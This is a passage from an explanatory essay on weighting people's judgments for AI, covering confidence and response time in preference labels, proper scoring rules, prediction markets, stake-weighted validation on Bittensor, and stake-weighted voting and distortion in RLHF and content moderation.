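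Choosing between long chatbot replies is a different task because raters spend most of their time reading. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's choices by speed separately, so that slow readers are not compared with fast ones, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score differences. In simulations, the method needed only 61–83% as much data as ordinary training. Response time was not a useful signal on the MultiPref dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the recorded time also included filling in strength ratings, categories and reasons.

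They also tried other signals of preference strength on MultiPref. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points. Asking another rater therefore seems to help more than asking the first how strongly they feel, though it also costs more.

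### Dropping the least confident labels

MultiPref's raters also stated their confidence. To test a simple filter, Huang and colleagues removed the labels marked "not confident" or "random guess" and trained a Llama model with DPO on the rest.

| Benchmark | All labels | Least confident removed |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 43.7% | 45.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 39.5% | 38.7% |

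The gain on Arena-Hard and the loss on uncorrected AlpacaEval each amount to about seven requests, so neither is good evidence that the filter helps or harms. The test was also mild, because the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels. Raters had marked 69% of the labels "absolutely confident" and another 27% "fairly confident".

Yet these confident raters often disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports an agreement score of only 0.27 for MultiPref, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The raters may not have been overconfident, since one person can be sure that they prefer the shorter reply while another is just as sure that they prefer the longer one. A better question for predicting other people's preferences would be "What percentage of users would choose this reply?" A developer can check the answers against a separate group of users.

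### Making honest confidence pay

If people gain influence by expressing confidence and aren't penalized for being confident and wrong, they have little reason to admit that they are unsure. A proper scoring rule gives them a reason, because their expected score is best when they report the probability they actually believe.

The Brier score is proper. Suppose someone believes that an answer is correct with probability $p$ but reports $r$. Their expected penalty is

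$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2 = p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if $r=p$. A rater who is 60% sure and says so expects a penalty of 0.24. Claiming to be 90% sure raises it to 0.33.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the same rater would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%. A developer who paid raters this way would teach them to claim certainty even when they leaned only slightly towards one answer.

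Scoring also lets the developer adjust for raters who are honest but badly calibrated. If the answers a rater gives with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the developer can give those answers a weight of 1.10 instead of 2.20. A reliable estimate requires enough scored answers at each level of confidence.

Both the payment and the correction need an outcome, so they can be used for forecasts and gold questions but not for matters of taste. If raters don't know which questions are gold, they have a reason to answer every question honestly, unless they care more about influencing the result than about the payment.

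The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec and colleagues recommend to discourage manipulation, scores people without checking their answers against an outcome. It rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers and scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share of votes divided by its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" gets 33% of the votes but the average prediction is 19%, so it scores 0.56, while "yes" scores −0.19. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect others to be honest too. The method could also reward honest preference labels, but a high score would show only that an answer was more common than people expected, so it wouldn't justify giving the rater's taste more weight.

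## Should people who risk money have more influence?

A bet penalises overconfidence, as a proper scoring rule does, but it also lets people choose how much to risk. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 35 cents serves as a forecast of a 35% chance. Each trader's weight depends on how much money they have and how much of it they are willing to bet, rather than being assigned by anyone.

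### How a price weights opinions

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out these weights for traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that makes a bettor's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. If the price is $p_m$ and a trader believes the chance is $p$, which is higher, the trader spends this fraction of their money on contracts:

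$$f = \frac{p-p_m}{1-p_m}$$

A trader whose belief is below the price bets a fraction $(p_m-p)/p_m$ against the event. The market settles at the price where the two sides want the same number of contracts, and that price is the average belief weighted by wealth:

$$p_m = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is each trader's share of all the money in the market.

Suppose one trader has $900 and believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, and another has $100 and believes the chance is 80%. The price is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 35 cents. At that price, the poorer trader spends $69 on about 198 contracts, and the richer one puts up $129 on the other side. If the event happens, the poorer trader ends up with about $229 and the richer one with $771. If it doesn't, they have $31 and $969.

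After a win, the poorer trader holds 23% of the money instead of 10%. If both traders keep their beliefs for the next event of this kind, the price will be 41 cents. The traders' shares of the money match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. An observer who starts out 90% sure that the richer trader's forecasts are right, and 10% sure that the poorer trader's are, would become 23% sure of the poorer trader's after seeing the event happen. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders with equal money and randomly chosen beliefs. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far, although no trader changed their beliefs.

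They also prove a limit on how much worse the price's forecasts can be than the best trader's. Suppose each forecast gets a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over any series of questions, the price's total penalty exceeds a trader's total by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that trader's starting share of the money. For a trader who starts with 10%, the limit is about 2.3, or an average of 0.023 per question over 100 questions.

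The limit is looser for traders who start with less. Suppose the poorer trader is right that events of this kind happen 80% of the time. Their $100 will typically overtake the other trader's $900 after about four events. If the other trader had started with $1 million, it would take about 17. Money reflects a track record only when its owner won it through earlier correct bets. Inherited money gets just as much weight until its owner loses it, and a rich trader who loses can deposit more.

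These results depend on how people bet. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes an objection by Manski, who showed that the price is much less informative about the average belief if traders care only about expected profit. In the example, the price would then be 30 cents, because the richer trader would sell at any higher price and could sell as many contracts as the poorer one could afford, however strongly the poorer one disagreed.

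More cautious gamblers often bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full amount on a probability between the gambler's own estimate and the market price. Each trader's weight is then their wealth multiplied by that fraction, which combines a money stake with a confidence weight. If the $900 trader bets half as much, the price rises to 39 cents.

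### What betting rewards

The main argument for markets is that they pay people to find things out. In a poll, if an engineer spends a week discovering that a model's benchmark score is inflated, her answer still counts the same as everyone else's. In a market, she can bet heavily against the model and profit if she is right. She also has a reason to act quickly, before somebody else finds the same flaw and moves the price.

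Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, make this case for the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988. Traders there risk more when they are more confident, and those who do badly may go broke or leave. The traders don't need to resemble the voters whose behaviour they predict. In the 2000 presidential election market, 75% of active traders were men, and 20% of traders came from Iowa, a state with 1% of the US population.

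Many traders may have little effect on the price. Maresca cites experiments in which accurate prices depended on a small group of "marginal traders", who corrected the biases of less active participants. A market can therefore be accurate even if most of its traders are poorly informed, provided the informed minority has enough money to outweigh them.

The Iowa market also limited how much influence wealth could give a trader. Each trader could invest between $5 and $500, so one newcomer could start with at most 100 times as much money as another. The limit also reduces the reward for research, since few people would spend a month studying a question for a chance at a few hundred dollars unless they enjoyed it.

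### The Iowa markets against the polls

Berg and colleagues compared the market's prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They used contracts that paid according to a candidate's share of the vote, so a 52% share paid 52 cents. The price was closer than the poll to the final result 74% of the time. More than 100 days before the election, the market was significantly more accurate than the polls in all five years.

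Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept these figures but object to the comparison. A poll in May measures how people would vote in May, while the market price is a forecast of the November result, and early leads usually shrink. They therefore used polls going back to 1952 to estimate how a lead on each of the last 200 days before an election translates into votes. Two hundred days out, each point above 50% in the polls corresponded to less than 0.4 of a point on election day.

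The adjusted polls were more accurate than the market in three of the five elections. The raw polls had missed the final result by an average of 4.46 points, compared with 2.41 for the market. Erikson and Wlezien also turned the polls into probabilities of winning and compared them with Iowa's contracts on who would win, which paid $1 for the winner and nothing for the loser. The polls did better in all four elections with such contracts. One reason is that prices in markets of this kind tend to overstate underdogs' chances, as Erikson and Wlezien (2012) point out. Odds in horse racing have a similar bias.

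Market prices can also be corrected for known biases, and when both polls and prices are corrected, the market may again be more accurate, as it was in the 2008 US elections. Berg and colleagues defend using raw polls because many subjects don't have enough history to work out an adjustment. That defence is weak for presidential elections but much stronger for AI, where nobody has fifty years of data on how early opinions about a new model's abilities compare with its eventual test results.

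### The same people, with and without trading

Comparing markets with election polls is a poor test of whether trading works better than asking people for forecasts, because polls ask people how they will vote. The Good Judgment Project's experiment in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* was a closer test, because it randomly assigned people to trade in a market, forecast alone or forecast in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the forecasts but less accurate than the weighted team forecasts.

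The teams' advantage was biggest in the early stages of long-running questions. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that polling people for forecasts reduced errors by 10–20%. He gives three reasons. First, about twenty questions were enough to identify skilled forecasters and give them more weight. Second, the algorithm could favour people who updated their forecasts often and in small steps, while a market rewards that habit only once it has made money. Third, a market relies on traders to bet more when they know more than others, and people are bad at judging when they do. Forecasters who considered themselves experts on a subject were not reliably more accurate than those who claimed less expertise.

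Teamwork could explain part of this result, since the traders worked alone. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) removed that difference by collecting both market orders and stated probabilities from the same people. Each time any of the 535 traders placed an order on one of 113 questions about world events, they also stated the probability they believed. The table shows Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

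| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Weighted and extremized beliefs | 0.210 |
| Market price combined with weighted beliefs | 0.210 |

The difference between the weighted beliefs and the price was not statistically significant, but the combination of the two did significantly better than the price alone. The traders therefore knew things that their trades had not fully reflected. The algorithm weighted people very unequally. It used only the most recent 20% of the stated beliefs, and someone with the best past record could get 10,000 times the weight of someone with the worst.

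A market's advantage over a simple mean seems to come largely from weighting people unequally and favouring recent information. An organiser can do both without a market, but needs resolved questions to calculate the weights, whereas a market produces a price from the first day.

In a later season, Atanasov and colleagues found no significant difference between team forecasts and a market with a different design. Among ordinary forecasters, the market scored 0.215 and the weighted teams 0.203. This market used an automated trader that always offered a price, so people didn't have to wait for someone to take the other side. The price depended on how many contracts people had bought:

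$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}$$

Here $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers of contracts bought on each side, and $b$ controls how far each purchase moves the price. The project set $b$ at 250, so buying 100 contracts raised the price from 50% to about 60%. In a separate randomised comparison, this design produced more accurate prices than a market where people traded only with one another, especially when few people were trading. Small groups may do even better without a market. In laboratory experiments with few traders and complex information, Healy (2010) found that repeatedly polling the group gave better results than a market where people traded only with one another.

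Atanasov and colleagues also checked whether money won in a market reflects forecasting skill. Traders who became superforecasters through their market earnings later forecast about as accurately as forecasters who qualified through their Brier scores. This result supports treating winnings as a track record, though only 21 of the newly promoted people came from the market. Earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than Brier scores, probably because a single large bet can greatly change a trader's total.

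Traders in the Good Judgment Project's markets began with $10,000 in play money, and most of the reward for doing well was a place on a public leaderboard. The project's experiments therefore compare ways of combining judgments but don't show whether risking one's own money makes people more accurate. Dana and colleagues cite earlier studies in which play-money markets were as accurate as real-money ones. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports a similar result for Hypermind, whose traders compete for prizes instead of betting their own money. It covers 1,141 markets over 12 years, but it is the company's own report, and questions differ between platforms. Atanasov thinks larger markets with strong real-money incentives might still beat weighted forecasts.

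### Bets that take years to settle

Many important questions about AI won't have an answer for years, and waiting is expensive for someone who bets real money. In Maresca's example, a trader sees a contract priced at 50 cents and believes the true chance is 60%. She expects to make 10 cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. But 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would grow to 61 cents in five years without any risk, so she has no reason to correct the price of a five-year contract.

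This long-horizon problem also pushes prices towards 50%. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If the price falls to 18 cents, a buyer can expect a return of 11%. If it rises to 22 cents, someone betting against the event must put up 78 cents and can expect a return of less than 3%. Traders will therefore correct a price that is too low more readily than one that is too high, so prices will make unlikely events seem more likely than most traders think they are. Maresca reports that an analysis of 1,787 markets found this pattern, with prices off by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points when more than 100 days remained.

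The two largest prediction markets now pay interest on open bets, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, so there has been little time to see whether interest improves long-range prices. Maresca tested the idea with simulated traders, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each of the 400 markets had ten traders, who received evidence about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95% and could put their money into bonds or shares instead of betting.

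Extending the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of error, while theory had predicted about six. Paying interest removed about 83% of the lost accuracy and raised the share of wealth traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging for questions about the next few years. However, all the traders had direct evidence about the true probability, and AI models may respond to interest rates more rationally than people do.

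Paying interest on bets would give people little reason to correct the price in a market on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Suppose the price is 3 cents and a sceptic believes the true chance is close to zero. Betting against extinction costs 97 cents and earns 3 cents after 74 years. The same 97 cents would grow to more than $17 if invested at 4% a year. If the market also paid 4% interest, the sceptic would no longer lose money by betting instead of investing, but the gain from being right would still be only about 0.04% a year. People who think 3 cents is too low have even less reason to trade, since they could never collect their winnings.

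### Inside knowledge of AI companies

Questions about AI companies often depend on things that some employees already know, such as a model's release date. When these employees bet in a market, their knowledge makes the price more accurate, but they profit at the expense of traders who don't have it. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have both courted insiders on the grounds that their bets provide a useful signal.

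AI companies have been less welcoming of insiders who bet. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI dismissed someone for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. The company did not disclose the employee's bets. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* adds that Unusual Whales, a financial data service, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on signs such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Those signs can't prove that a trader had inside information, and they would miss an insider who placed a modest bet from an old account.

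In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer over Polymarket bets that allegedly made $1.2 million. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that the bets concerned Google's list of the year's most popular searches, not its AI models. According to the complaint, one bet was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025, when the market put the chance near zero. If the allegations are true, the market's estimate was badly wrong, and the engineer's bets moved it in the right direction.

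How far an insider moves the price depends on money as well as knowledge. Suppose a third trader with $1,000 joins the earlier example and knows for certain that the event will happen. If everyone bets by the Kelly rule, the price rises only from 35 to 67.5 cents, because the other two traders, who don't know, hold half of the money. In practice, they may notice the large bet and change their minds. They may also leave because they expect to lose to insiders, and the price would then no longer reflect what they knew.

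Insiders can also bet their winnings on subjects they know nothing about. Someone who makes $1 million from confidential search data can bet it on when AI will automate programming, and that opinion will affect the price as much as any other $1 million bet. In the Kelly result, all past profits count as evidence of good judgment, but these profits show only that the insider had access to Google's data.

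### Staking tokens on AI models

Some projects also use money stakes to judge AI models. The largest is Bittensor, a network that pays people in a cryptocurrency called TAO. It consists of many markets called subnets, each for a particular task such as translation. Miners run AI models that do the task, and validators score their work. Validators gain influence by locking up TAO as a stake or persuading other holders to stake TAO on them.

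Bittensor combines the validators' scores using a stake-weighted median. It sorts the scores and adds up the stake behind them until it reaches half of the total. The score at that point becomes the benchmark, and the system trims scores too far from it before deciding what each miner earns.

Suppose the largest validator gives a model 0.20, and three others with equal stakes give it 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. These are the results with two different sizes of stake for the largest validator:

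| Largest validator's share of the stake | Ordinary median | Stake-weighted mean | Stake-weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

An outlying validator with 40% of the stake has little effect on the stake-weighted median but a large effect on the mean. If that validator holds more than half the stake, their score becomes the median regardless of what everyone else reports. The method works well only if no person or coordinated group holds a majority, and takeovers are cheaper where stakes are concentrated.

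Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied daily records of 121,567 wallets (accounts) in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, but that figure includes miners, whose stakes don't affect the scoring. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% in the median subnet, still enough for a majority.

Lui and Sun also found almost no correlation between miners' stakes and how well validators rated their work, so a larger stake was no sign of a better model. Yet miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stakes (0.50 to 0.80) than with their ratings (0.10 to 0.30).

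This is weaker evidence about the validators, whose stakes determine how much their scores count. The correlation between their stakes and performance was higher, at 0.45 to 0.65, but "performance" here means agreement with the median of all the validators in the subnet. Large validators help to set the consensus that others have a reason to follow, so the correlation would probably be positive even if the validators scored models badly.

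Validators on Bittensor also earn more when their scores are closer to the stake-weighted majority. A validator who correctly spots a flaw that everyone else has missed earns less, unlike a trader who makes money by correctly disagreeing with the market, because no later event shows that the validator was right. This system rewards people for predicting the largest holders' opinions, so a growing stake doesn't show that its owner judges AI models well.

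The data stop on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values its subnets, so the figures may not describe the present network. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. They recommend capping large stakes and linking rewards more closely to performance, but FLock.io's own platform has a rule similar to Bittensor's. *AIArena* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the platform scores each AI model by the stake-weighted mean of its validators' scores and pays validators more for larger stakes and for scores closer to that mean.

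The rule may do less harm in AIArena, because its validators test models on questions with known answers. Honest validators who run the same test should report the same accuracy, and if they do, the weights make no difference. The stake then serves mainly as a deposit that discourages lying. If the validators were judging how polite a chatbot sounds, the same rule would let the richest validators decide what counts as polite.

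Numerai, an American hedge fund, uses stakes more like bets. Outside data scientists send it predictions about shares and can stake its cryptocurrency on them, and the fund weights each prediction by its stake when combining them. Numerai can later check the predictions against share prices, which lets it pay the participants who did well and destroy part of the others' stakes.

If two participants start with equal stakes, and one stake grows by 1% a week while the other shrinks by 1%, the first participant will have earned a 2.8-to-1 advantage in weight after a year. But a newcomer can get the same advantage on their first day by depositing 2.8 times the second participant's stake. We can't tell from the fund's profits how well stakes identify good models, because averaging many models helps even with equal weights. A better test would combine the same predictions twice, weighting them once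 by all stakes and once by only the stakes people had won through earlier predictions, and compare the results.

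## Should the people most affected count for more?

Weighting by money favours people who can afford to risk it, while weighting by personal stake favours people who will have to live with the result, like the tenant in the earlier housing-benefit example.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) write, "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." By stakes they mean how much a decision would change a person's interests, which include money and everything else that makes a life go well. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake in it.

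They argue that people already accept this idea in many settings. A town's residents make decisions about the town, and each person decides alone what to believe, because nobody else has a stake in it. Equal votes in national elections also fit the idea, since citizens have roughly similar stakes in who governs.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also turn the principle into a voting rule. In a choice between options $x$ and $y$, person $i$ gets the weight

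$$w_i = \left|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))\right|$$

where $I_i(x)$ measures how well off the person would be under $x$, and the function $f$ can give priority to people who are badly off. If $f$ is the natural logarithm, someone who would fall from 10 to 5 gets the same weight, 0.69, as someone who would fall from 100 to 50. When everyone votes for their own interests, the votes for $x$ add up to all the gains from choosing it, and the votes for $y$ add up to all the losses. The majority therefore always picks the option with the higher total.

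Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed even if everyone's stakes can be measured, because stakes show how much a decision matters to a person but not which option the person wants. A benefits office may know that claimants have a lot at stake in how an AI system handles appeals without knowing whether they would rather appeal by phone or in writing.

### What equal votes can cost

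Distortion measures how far a voting rule can fall short of the best total welfare:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{total welfare under the best option}}{\text{total welfare under the chosen option}}$$

A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any situation, and 1 is perfect.

*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a dispute over taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Suppose that, of 100 residents, 10 are renters who each gain 100 points of welfare if the city allows more affordable housing, and 90 are homeowners who each gain one point if it doesn't. Allowing the housing is worth 1,000 points in total, and blocking it is worth 90. With equal votes, the homeowners win by 90 to 10, and the city gets about one eleventh of the welfare it could have had.

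If each renter had 10,000 points at stake instead, the votes would be the same but the distortion would be over 1,100. Flanigan and colleagues show that distortion has no upper limit for any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings alone.

Weighting votes by stake reverses the result, to 1,000 against 90. If each person votes for their favourite of $m$ options, and each vote is weighted by what that favourite is worth to the voter, the rule's distortion is never more than $m$. No option can be worth more in total than the sum of all the weights, because nobody gets more from any option than from their favourite. The winner is worth at least $1/m$ of that sum, because its weighted votes make up at least that share and equal what it is worth to the people who cast them.

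No other single-winner rule can do much better, because stakes don't show how much people value their second choice. Suppose half the voters rank three options A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A, all with equal stakes. With these same rankings and stakes, C could be almost as good as everyone's favourite, which would make it worth nearly twice as much in total as A or B, or it could be worth nothing to anyone.

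Weighting votes by stake doesn't guarantee a good outcome under many popular voting rules, such as the Borda count, because they can choose an option that nobody ranks first. If half the voters rank four options A, C, D, B and the other half rank them B, C, D, A, the Borda count picks C, even if people care only about getting their favourite.

The weights don't need to be exact. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if the estimates overstate some people's stakes relative to others' by up to a factor of $\delta$, the distortion grows by at most that factor. In the housing example, the renters win as long as the city estimates that each has more than nine times as much at stake as an owner. The true figure is 100, so the renters would still win if the estimate were 11 times too low.

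### How much RLHF can lose

RLHF ranks answers by Borda count under the conditions described earlier, so it might seem to have unlimited distortion too. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, find a limit by assuming that people choose less consistently when they care less. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, who prefers A to B with probability

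$$\sigma\big(\beta(u_A-u_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function, $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the answers' values to that person, and a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. With $\beta = 5$, someone who gets everything from one answer and nothing from the other chooses correctly 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, the figure is 62%.

Choices therefore contain some information about how much people care, but not enough. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every answer, including A, then wins almost exactly half its comparisons. No amount of such data would show that A is worth 0.20 to the average user and the others only 0.08.

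Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 for $\beta = 5$. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that applies the idea of maximal lotteries to chatbots, achieves this limit. RLHF's worst case is about twice as bad or more when $\beta$ is large.

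It can be far worse when the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, as it usually does in RLHF. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and three people in 10,000 value only answer B. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. If almost every comparison involves C, the reward model learns mainly how often A and B beat C. B beats C about 3.5 times in 10,000 and A about 2.7 times, so B gets the higher score. If the chatbot hardly ever wrote C before training, it must choose mainly between A and B, and it will choose B, although A is worth over 300 times as much to the average person.

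This example depends on people comparing answers that the chatbot hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when each answer appears in the comparisons as often as the chatbot gives it. That case is closer to what Anthropic did.

The model also probably makes it too easy for the housing to pass. If we rescale the example so that a renter gains 1 and an owner loses 0.01, then with $\beta = 5$ the owners choose almost at random and the housing passes with 54% of the vote. Real owners would probably know which result they preferred, even with so little to lose.

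A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that a single training run can achieve Gölz and colleagues' best limit on distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so the single policy was worse for the worst-served group than random choice. In a second test, using AI-generated ratings of six answers to a question, the figures were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

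Each person can have the coffee or the tone of letter they prefer, but a city can't allow taller buildings for renters and ban them for owners.

### Seats for the people a comment targets

Moderating online comments also requires one decision for everyone, since a platform either removes a comment or leaves it up. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose who decides. The developer fills 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender and race, and can vary the mix by topic, for example by reserving six seats for women when a comment mentions #MeToo. An AI model then predicts how individual raters in an existing dataset would rate the comment. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit the developer's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

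An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.87 for White raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60, and the overall error to 0.61. When Gordon and colleagues gave the model raters' groups but not their individual identities, the overall error was 0.81. Group membership alone therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, so it is a weak guide to what an affected person thinks.

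Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data implied, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but there are no agreed correct answers to show whether the new decisions were better.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) worry in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the person choosing a jury may not recognise whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors who confirm their own view. Their system first predicts which group a comment targets and then how raters from that group would score it. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it identified the targeted groups exactly for 58% and at least partly for 81%. Its predictions of the targeted raters' average score were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that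 ignored who the raters were.

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for listening to the targeted group. Its members would suffer the harm, and they probably know most about it. Only the first is an argument from personal stake. The second depends on their knowledge, so a developer could ask how accurate their judgments are. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find comments that members of the group should review, and warn against replacing those people with the predictions.

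For chatbot safety, *DICES Dataset* (2023) offers data for comparing such rules. It contains many ratings of each conversation, details about the raters, and the spread of votes within each demographic group. The ratings cover five categories, which *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. The dataset balances its raters across demographic groups, which differs from weighting by stake because it gives each group a similar voice on every conversation, whether or not the conversation concerns that group.

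*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree with one another instead of by demographics. It cites agreement scores of 0.27 for a dataset about emotions and 0.46 for one about hate speech. Such groups may predict ratings better than demographic groups do, but people who agree don't necessarily have the same amount at stake.

### Who sets the stakes?

A developer who decides which groups a comment harms also decides whose opinion counts. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would base such decisions on a theory of justice, because measuring stakes means comparing how well different people's lives are going.

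Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that people disagree about justice, and that using one theory to set everyone's weight stops them from deciding this question themselves. They also argue that the approach gives too much power to badly off people whom a decision barely affects. That second objection doesn't apply to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, which gives a person whose situation hardly changes a weight close to zero. The objection about disagreement is stronger, because somebody has to choose $f$, and a different choice can change who wins.

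Angell and Huseby would weight people's votes only by how much each decision affects them. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to one person and very little to the other two, who oppose it. Equal votes would defeat every proposal two to one, while weighted votes would let each person win the decision they care about most. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that wealthy people may sometimes get more influence because they have more interests, but argue that losing a home or a way of life can outweigh losing a lot of money. Collecting the information needed to set the weights could also invade people's privacy.

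Unequal weights may also seem insulting, as Mill's extra votes for the educated did. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme too, but weighting by stake doesn't imply that anyone has better judgment, and the same person can have a large weight on one decision and a small one on the next. They think equal votes can be more disrespectful when people with little at stake overrule those with a lot. This is a good answer to the charge of ranking people by wisdom, but a homeowner may still resent an official for treating a fall in her house's value as a minor loss.

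Extra seats in a discussion may cause less resentment than extra votes. Flanigan and colleagues mention an Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people, in which the organisers deliberately over-represented Indigenous people in some groups.

### Making people choose what matters most

Asking people to state their own stakes avoids relying on the official's judgment, but it gives everyone a reason to claim the maximum. Several voting systems address this by requiring people to give up something elsewhere to gain influence on one decision.

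Under quadratic voting, the cost of votes for an option is the square of their number. A person with 10 credits could give three votes to option A and one to option B, since $3^2+1^2 = 10$. Each extra vote for an option costs more than the last, so people stop buying when the next vote isn't worth its cost. If they think every vote improves their chances equally, they buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If every vote cost the same, they would spend all their credits on their favourite option.

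In the original theory, people buy the votes with money. Flanigan and colleagues point out that this underestimates the stakes of poorer people, to whom each dollar matters more. In the housing example, suppose each owner buys one vote. A renter, with 100 times as much at stake, would buy 100 votes if a dollar meant the same to both. But if a dollar matters 20 times as much to the renter, she buys only five, and the ten renters lose by 50 votes to 90. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits that they can't buy or sell removes this problem, though anyone who can open several accounts can get each vote for fewer credits.

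Storable votes let people save votes for later decisions. Suppose five people each receive one vote for each of three decisions. Two tenants skip the first two decisions and cast all three of their votes on the third, which concerns rents. The other three people cast one vote on each decision, so the tenants win the third by six votes to three. With only one vote each in total, the tenants would have had nothing to save. Voters also have to guess whether a more important decision will come up later.

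A third approach puts several issues on the ballot and gives everyone the same budget of voting weight to divide across the issues. In the version Flanigan and colleagues analyse, the squares of a person's weights can add up to at most 1. Someone with stakes of 4 in public transport and 3 in road repairs would choose weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and so would someone with stakes of 40 and 30. These weights show which issue matters more to each person, but not who has more at stake overall.

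The result therefore depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose the ballot also has a second question, in which each owner has one point at stake and the renters have none. The owners split their budgets evenly, with a weight of 0.71 on each issue, and defeat the housing by about 64 to 10. If each owner instead has 100 points at stake in the second question, they put nearly all their weight there and the renters win the housing vote by 10 to 0.9. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the distortion on each issue is at most $\delta m^2$, where $\delta$ is the largest ratio between any two people's total stakes. The proof assumes that people vote honestly and consider every result equally likely before they vote.

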